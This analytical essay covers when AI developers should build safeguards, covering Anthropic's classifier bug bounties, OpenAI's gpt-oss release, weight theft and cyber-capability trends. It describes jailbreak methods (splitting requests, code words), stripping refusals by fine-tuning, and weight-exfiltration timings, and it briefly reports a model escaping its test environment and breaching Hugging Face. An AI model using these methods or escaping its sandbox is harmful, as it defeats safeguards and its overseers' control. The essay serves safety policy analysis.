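To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively took part. They tried to extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, and the researchers warn that it may be too high. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

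One report seemed at first to show a successful attempt to get past the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype survived thousands of hours of human attack, but it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The team brought refusals down sharply by writing many more rules about harmless content, adjusting the limits and varying the training examples more. The company had to repeat part of the testing on the replacements.

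In the public demonstration of February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader helped the attackers by letting them quickly check whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have repaired them.

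The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration, nearly four-fifths of the hours estimated for the whole two-month bounty. A company can evidently shorten this part of the lead time by inviting more people. Rebuilding a filter that refuses too much is probably harder to speed up.

Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic ran another bounty with its new classifiers guarding Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it identified fixes for them. Anthropic's report on the Opus 4 safeguards includes tests of the pre-release classifiers, but some of its evidence comes from large-scale human testing of earlier ones.

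### What the next version changed

The first classifiers had a weakness that took about a year to fix. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two kinds of attack that still worked. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example across several functions in a program, and asks the model to combine them. In the other, the attacker tells the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looks harmless to a filter that hasn't seen the question.

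*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing. To reduce the computation required, Anthropic added a lightweight first check that examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The system sends only suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection.

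Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Anthropic did find one high-risk vulnerability.

The lead time therefore depends on what counts as a working safeguard. By May 2025, Anthropic had classifiers good enough to release Opus 4, but it needed until early 2026 to fix a flaw in their basic design. Later safeguards may also be faster to build than the first, because once the method exists, researchers can cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new examples. The lead-time argument is strongest when a company has never built that kind of protection. A company that cites it for a fifth or sixth activation should have to show which part of the work is still slow.

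### More than 100 security controls

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to have security controls ready before it trained an ASL-3 model and safeguards against misuse ready before it released one.

Anthropic designed its controls around six routes of attack: staff devices, outside suppliers and software, physical break-ins, cloud systems, the use of limited access to gain more, and the removal of data. Under the two-person rule for access to the weights, staff must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and their permission expires automatically. Company computers block software that isn't on an approved list. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. The company also sets decoys to reveal intruders.

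Most of these are established practices at other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic still had to fit them into everyone's daily work and hire people to run them. In its standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and the figure was 5.2 per cent by the launch of Opus 4. Anthropic had written about the two-person rule in July 2023, 22 months before that launch. Outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements.

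Anthropic made the standard easier to meet eight days before the launch. According to its change log, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision, but its definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. Those employees are the best placed to steal a model. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic would have missed its original target, but it suggests that even a company that starts early can run short of time, and that it may then relax the requirement instead of moving the launch.

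### OpenAI's trial run on o3

OpenAI gained time by testing its biology safeguards on o3 and other models below its High threshold. By 18 June 2025, monitors were screening for suspicious biological requests, blocking answers that seemed unsafe and sending cases to automated review, with people stepping in when needed. OpenAI did not say which faults the trial exposed.

ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, came out 29 days later. The company would have struggled to set up the whole arrangement in that time. Testing alone required two kinds of specialist, because most people skilled at breaking AI safeguards lacked the biological knowledge to judge the answers, and most biologists had little experience of attacking models. For the most sophisticated tests, OpenAI formed teams that included both.

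OpenAI had anticipated the problem in April 2025, when it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that stronger models would require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". It promised early investment in both measurement and safeguards. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 93 days later, almost the same interval as between the releases of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.

### When should work begin?

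A simple rule turns the argument into a starting point. Suppose a developer scores its models on a dangerous capability, and the score rises steadily. Let T be the threshold, g the gain per month, L the lead time in months, and m the largest amount by which a test might understate the true score. Over the lead time, the score will rise by g × L. The developer should therefore begin when the measured score reaches:

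T − gL − m

Suppose a safeguard is needed once a model's capability reaches 100 points, capability rises 5 points a month, the safeguard takes 6 months to build, and tests can underestimate capability by 10 points. Work should then begin when a model scores 100 − 30 − 10 = 60, because its true capability could be 70, in which case its successor would reach 100 six months later.

A developer that waited for a measured score of 90 could already be at the threshold, with six months of work still to do. If the lead time were 12 months instead of six, the developer would have to start work at 30. Doubling the monthly gain instead would have the same effect. Cutting the lead time to three months would let the developer wait until 75.

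The rule assumes constant testing. If the developer tests only every three months, a model could score just under 60 on one test and almost 75 on the next. To be safe, the developer would have to start building the safeguard after any test with a score of 45 or more.

These numbers are illustrative, and no developer has a single reliable score for the danger of a model. Both g and L are forecasts that could be wrong. A company also has some control over both, since it can slow its releases or put more people on the safeguards. If it stopped development altogether, g would fall to zero and the lead time would no longer matter, so the reason for starting early is partly to allow development to continue.

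OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI self-improvement, but uses a milestone instead of a score. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made "significant progress" on the research, operations and security required for Critical.

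The High threshold therefore has its own security requirements and is also a deadline for preparing for Critical. The start rule is also least reliable for self-improvement. If models begin to speed up research, g will rise during the lead time, and a developer that based its schedule on the earlier rate will start too late.

### Safety buffers in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy added a safety margin to cover the gaps between tests. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing that would have been needed to train the model without any improvement in technique. The company promised to test a model after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger.

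Suppose the danger begins at 60 units. The tests should then give a warning at 10. A model just below 10 would pass, and the next test would come just before 40, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase while the company completed its evaluation.

This buffer allowed for late detection but not for the time needed to build safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. A company that really will pause can start building later, because it doesn't have to finish the work before the next model arrives. The policy has since changed a great deal. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports.

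### Does building early mean switching on early?

Lead time is a good reason to build a safeguard before anyone needs it, but a weaker reason to switch it on that early. A company could finish a classifier, test it thoroughly and keep it in reserve until a model came close to the threshold. Customers would then keep full use of the weaker models.

Anthropic's second reason is that some faults show only in live use. When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic expected operating under the new standard to uncover "new and perhaps unexpected issues". It also said its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

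The record on classifiers only partly supports the argument that developers should switch safeguards on early to find their faults. Anthropic discovered the 128-token error in a bounty and the universal jailbreak in a demonstration. It measured an improved classifier's refusals by running it on 5,000 stored conversations, which didn't affect users. A developer can also run a filter silently on live traffic, recording what it would have blocked while letting the answers through. These methods catch many of the faults without switching the safeguard on early.

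Other faults are harder to find until a safeguard is enforced. Attackers adapt to a filter only if it blocks them, and legitimate researchers have no reason to apply for an exemption until it gets in their way. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak, but it can't be sure it can do that until it has had to. The case for imposing safeguards early is strongest for security controls. A rule that two people must approve access to the model weights does nothing until staff have to obey it, and until then the company can't see where they need exceptions. After the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

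Some rehearsals have no effect on users. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, although the model had not reached the threshold that would require one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed it. The evidence cutoff was 20 August and Anthropic finished the report on 26 October, so even a trial document took more than two months. Anthropic later promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

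Activating a safeguard early is easier to defend as a trial than as a permanent restriction. Anthropic had a separate reason to activate safeguards for Opus 4, since it could not rule out that the model needed them. o3 is a better test of the lead-time argument because OpenAI had judged that it was below the threshold. Once OpenAI had fixed the faults that the trial exposed, lead time gave it little reason to keep restricting o3's users, but it announced no end date for the restrictions.

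## What cannot be undone once model weights are released or stolen?

A developer that still controls its model can remove a safeguard it added too early, and can usually add one later if it left it out. A hosted model stays under the developer's control because it runs only on computers that the developer or its partners manage, and customers reach it over the internet. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, changes to the developer's own version don't affect that copy.

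After releasing a hosted model, a developer can still detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

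A developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, as a US government order showed in June 2026. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, attacks the order in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He recounts that a letter arrived on a Friday afternoon telling Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling both models for every customer. Nobody could have carried out a similar order against weights that people had already downloaded.

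Withdrawing a model does not take back the answers users already have or undo any damage they have done with them. OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion covers damage of that kind. With weights, the irreversible step is the release or theft itself, which may come long before anyone knows whether harm will follow.

### Why trained-in safeguards do not last

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without its classifiers and monitors. Refusals are harder to remove because the developer trained them into the model itself. But refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to dangerous requests and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model further to answer the requests it was trained to refuse. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less computing than the original training because the model already has the knowledge.

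In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that a short extra stage of training brought an OpenAI model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its score on a test of general scientific knowledge. Attackers don't always need to retrain the model. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

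Anthropic's rules for ASL-3 models require the company to show through adversarial testing that attackers are very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote warns that it may be "difficult or impossible" to show this once the weights are public, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards. Under its own rules, Anthropic could therefore hardly release a model openly if it needs ASL-3 protection.

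A developer could instead try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect. A stricter filter might work better, though an attacker could try to train the model on the missing material.

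### gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to launch gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July, Sam Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2025). His colleague Aidan Clark also said the model "can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

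During the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having High capability in biology. The agent's monitoring and blocking would have been useless for gpt-oss, an open model, so OpenAI needed to know before releasing gpt-oss whether an attacker could raise its biology capability to High.

Wallace and colleagues tried to find out by acting as an attacker. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers.

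For biology, OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to search the web and gave it specialised questions. Early versions lagged furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 plant errors in published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

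The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than experts at correcting protocols.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. The altered model never outscored o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

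According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. The company released gpt-oss on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), 25 days after Altman announced the delay.

The study probably didn't find the worst case. Its training sets were small, its software tools were simple, and it did not try to restore the filtered biology knowledge through further large-scale training. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for weapons work. The comparison was also biased against gpt-oss because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, and so probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

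The results are also less reassuring than "below High" suggests. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of the same improvement. OpenAI had also said in July that its models before ChatGPT agent were already on the verge of High, so matching o3 may have left gpt-oss only slightly below the threshold. People will be able to work on those weights for years, with cheaper computing and techniques that did not exist in August 2025.

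Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small but warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High or Critical. If progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

### Which thieves does ASL-3 cover?

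Theft gives someone else the weights without any such testing. It also spares the thief the cost of training the model. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

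Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, state-sponsored attacks that use broad, untargeted methods, and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Shortly before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic also excluded insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights.

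Anthropic says its standard leaves out the strongest outside attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons laboratories if the stolen model is dangerous mainly because it helps novices. But this reasoning covers only what the first thief does with the model. A state agency could sell, leak or lose its copy, and then the terrorist groups that the standard is meant to stop would have it too.

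### How long does a theft take?

Anthropic's limits on outbound data make use of the size of the weights. The time needed to copy a model over a network is:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having about a trillion of them. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could compress the weights before sending them, usually with some loss of quality. The last column of the table assumes compression to half a byte per parameter.

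| Outbound speed | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

At the fastest speed, the copy could be complete before anyone had investigated the first alert, while at the slowest, a security team would have days to notice and block the traffic. Compressing the weights cuts that time by three-quarters, and using several connections at once cuts it further. The company still needs its other controls because someone who carries the weights out on a storage drive avoids the speed limit altogether.

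A company can tightly limit the rate at which data leaves its systems and still serve customers, because answers are small. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text each second, at about four bytes per token. Tight limits are difficult because the same systems also send out other data, including logs, backups and the weights themselves when engineers move them between data centres. Anthropic found that it had to work out how data was leaving its systems to set limits, which also helped it detect intruders. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025.

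Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. RAND points out that this conflicts with how companies usually sell models, because customers expect online access at any time.

### RAND's levels and the public record

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, wiretaps and attacks through suppliers. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a nation state that has made the company a priority target. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its framework called only for SL2.

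Defences against the strongest attackers are at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a proposed standard for the top security level. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, which makes it harder to accept that ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the best access from the threats it covers.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both were much weaker than the models developers now protect, so the leaks are better evidence of how weights get out than of what people could do with today's models.

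In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They were a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including one who worked for a third-party contractor, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic told reporters it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond a vendor's systems, The Next Web reports. The reports describe people using the model, which Anthropic could stop by closing their accounts. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model after their accounts were closed.

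Public reports are a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A careful spy who copies a model has good reason to keep it secret, and the developer may never find out.

### Do protected weights buy only a few months?

Even perfect security might only delay the spread of a capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of 29 May that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is measured on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the gap of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points, so the newer figures don't show open models catching up. The lag also depends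 on the task, and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity directly and published the results in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

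These figures weaken the case for guarding weights without limit. If anyone can download an equally capable model in four months, preventing a theft today only delays the thief by about four months. Models can also be copied through distillation, which RAND describes as training a new model on an existing one's answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that developers cannot lock up their methods as they can a single file, because a short conversation may be enough to pass some of them on.

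Still, the average lag may not hold for the next model. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large gains in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggested that they had not yet done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 nevertheless outperformed GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks.

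Open models also lag behind closed ones partly because closed developers guard their weights. If they published the weights of their best models at launch, there would be no lag. Researchers measure the lag from a closed model's release, so a thief who stole an unreleased model could gain a lead of more than four months.

### Can defenders use the months?

AISI's answer to the short lag is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. Whether this works depends on how fast they are. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a capability, and an open model with that capability arrives L months after the closed one. If defenders start at once and D is longer than L, the public is exposed for:

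D − L months

If the lag is four months and defenders need six, the exposure lasts two months. If they need 24 months, it lasts 20, so protecting the weights has shortened it by only a sixth. If they don't start until the open model appears, the exposure lasts for the full time they need, and the delay has only postponed it.

The evidence on D is mixed. Krikorian reports that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox. But by late May 2026, about seven weeks after announcing the model on 7 April, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. At that pace, patching the rest would take about two more years.

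That projection is crude, because some maintainers may have had the reports for only a few days, and Krikorian notes that most of the flaws are not working exploits. He thinks the problem is that too few people are available to sort and fix what the model finds. If so, a developer that restricts a model to buy time for defenders should also help pay for the repairs.

A lag of a few months may help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A browser maker can send out an update within days, while new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take longer. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields, so its figure of four to seven months may not apply to biology.

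### The case for open weights

Some of the benefits of open weights come from the same permanence that makes them risky. Users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it to stay the same, because no provider can change or retire it. AISI lists these advantages alongside the risks, and some of its safety research needs access to weights. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening in June 2026, but an organisation running its own copy of an open model would have kept it.

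Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable than GLM-5.2 on the network attack. Low prices help attackers as well as small companies that want to test their own defences.

Krikorian argues that openness favours defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. The patching figures in his article make that doubtful, at least in the short run, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and most of the 1,596 flaws were still unpatched. His argument is more convincing about defenders' access to models than about their numbers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that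 Hugging Face used an open-weight GLM model to investigate the July 2026 break-in, because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions such an investigation requires.

A developer that is unsure can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are published. Waiting therefore makes sense while there is a realistic chance of learning something that would change the decision. In the meantime, users lose the benefits of having the weights, which for gpt-oss meant about three weeks' use of a new open model. A year's wait would be harder to justify, particularly to defenders who need a model that answers their questions while an attack is under way.

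## How far can capability jump between model generations?

A company that designs safeguards only for its present model will be late if the next one crosses a capability threshold that the present one is well below. This can happen quickly. OpenAI's models, for example, went from a possible High rating in cybersecurity to Critical in less than seven months of 2026.

The strength of this argument depends on how much capability usually increases from one model to the next. The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where AISI has run the same tests on successive models.

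### Three simulated networks

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

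Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before, and this version did so without a new release. A company that tests a model only at launch could miss such a gain.

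AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

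AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, failed the Zero Energy range every time, while the two later models solved it in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The measured size of a jump between model generations depends on the test. A move from no successes to all successes probably overstates the change, because AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A graded test shows a smaller difference. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, about 2.5 times as many as the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. Neither model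 solved any of the challenges that Irregular classes as Elite, and they scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent.

Capability can also jump without changing the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

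### How fast does cyber capability double?

AISI has too few ranges to calculate a trend, so it uses a larger set of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and has timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

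In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this suggests the gains weren't confined to one company's models.

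The task set is now too easy for the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task, a low limit that keeps results comparable between models. The tasks can still show that a model's ability exceeds the range they cover, but not by how much.

Other measurements also show rapid growth. Using METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In December, AISI saw no evidence that the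 acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, that finding is based on past models, and an exponential curve fitted to a handful of models is a weak basis for predicting the next one.

### Biology has moved less evenly

In Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, the benefit over the control group roughly tripled from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, from about 13 points to 38. Most of this apparent jump may come from model size, because Opus 4 is a larger kind of model than Sonnet 3.7, and the benefit with Sonnet 4 was only about 17 points. The groups were so small that even the larger increase is uncertain.

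OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. ChatGPT agent did much better than o3 on SecureBio's hardest questions, but neither it nor GPT-5.3-Codex, released almost seven months later, matched the median expert on laboratory protocols. A developer can't assume that the doubling time for hacking also applies to biological capability.

### Sudden leaps or approximate continuity?

Experts disagree about whether to expect abrupt jumps. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, warns that capability could leap suddenly and leave society unprepared. Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, instead assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will not jump far if inputs such as computing power rise gradually.

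The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Approximate continuity concerns the relation between inputs and capability, so it allows capability to rise very quickly if the inputs do. Developers also release models at intervals, so the public sees a smooth curve as a series of steps. If capability doubles every D months and a company releases a model every t months, each model is stronger than the last by a factor of:

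2^(t ÷ D)

Suppose capability doubles every four months and models come out every three. Each model is then 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as capable as the one before. A model that seems safely below a threshold, at 60 per cent of it, would be followed by one at about 100 per cent, even though capability grew at a steady rate.

The table shows the size of the step for other intervals and doubling times. The percentage in brackets is the share of the threshold that a model must have reached for its successor to cross it.

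| Time between releases | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times (77%) | 1.6 times (64%) | 1.7 times (59%) |
| 6 months | 1.7 times (59%) | 2.4 times (41%) | 2.8 times (35%) |
| 12 months | 2.8 times (35%) | 5.9 times (17%) | 8 times (13%) |

An error in the estimated doubling time can greatly change how capable a developer expects its next model to be. A developer that relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have expected a model at 60 per cent of the threshold to be followed three months later by one at 78 per cent. A shorter doubling time also means that work on safeguards has to start earlier. If safeguards take six months to build and the doubling time is four months, work has to begin when a model is at about 35 per cent of the threshold.

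These figures are based on the simplifying assumption that danger is a single quantity that grows in proportion to the time horizon. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and no developer defines its thresholds this way.

If Google DeepMind is right about continuity, the developer has an advantage over everyone else because it can test checkpoints during training. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would show gains of about 19 per cent each, while a customer who sees only quarterly releases would find gains of nearly 70 per cent. Continuity is therefore a good reason to test often, but it is a weak reason to delay safeguards unless the company has tested recently enough to know how capable its model is. The assumption is also little help in predicting what happens when a company suddenly trains with far more computing power, since the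 inputs would then have jumped.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers debated whether some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

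Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored answers. For example, a ten-part answer might get credit only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. A model that is right on 80 per cent of the parts would then score 11 per cent, one at 90 per cent would score 35 per cent, and one at 99 per cent would score 90 per cent. Steady improvement on the parts can therefore produce a score that stays low and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden jumps became smooth.

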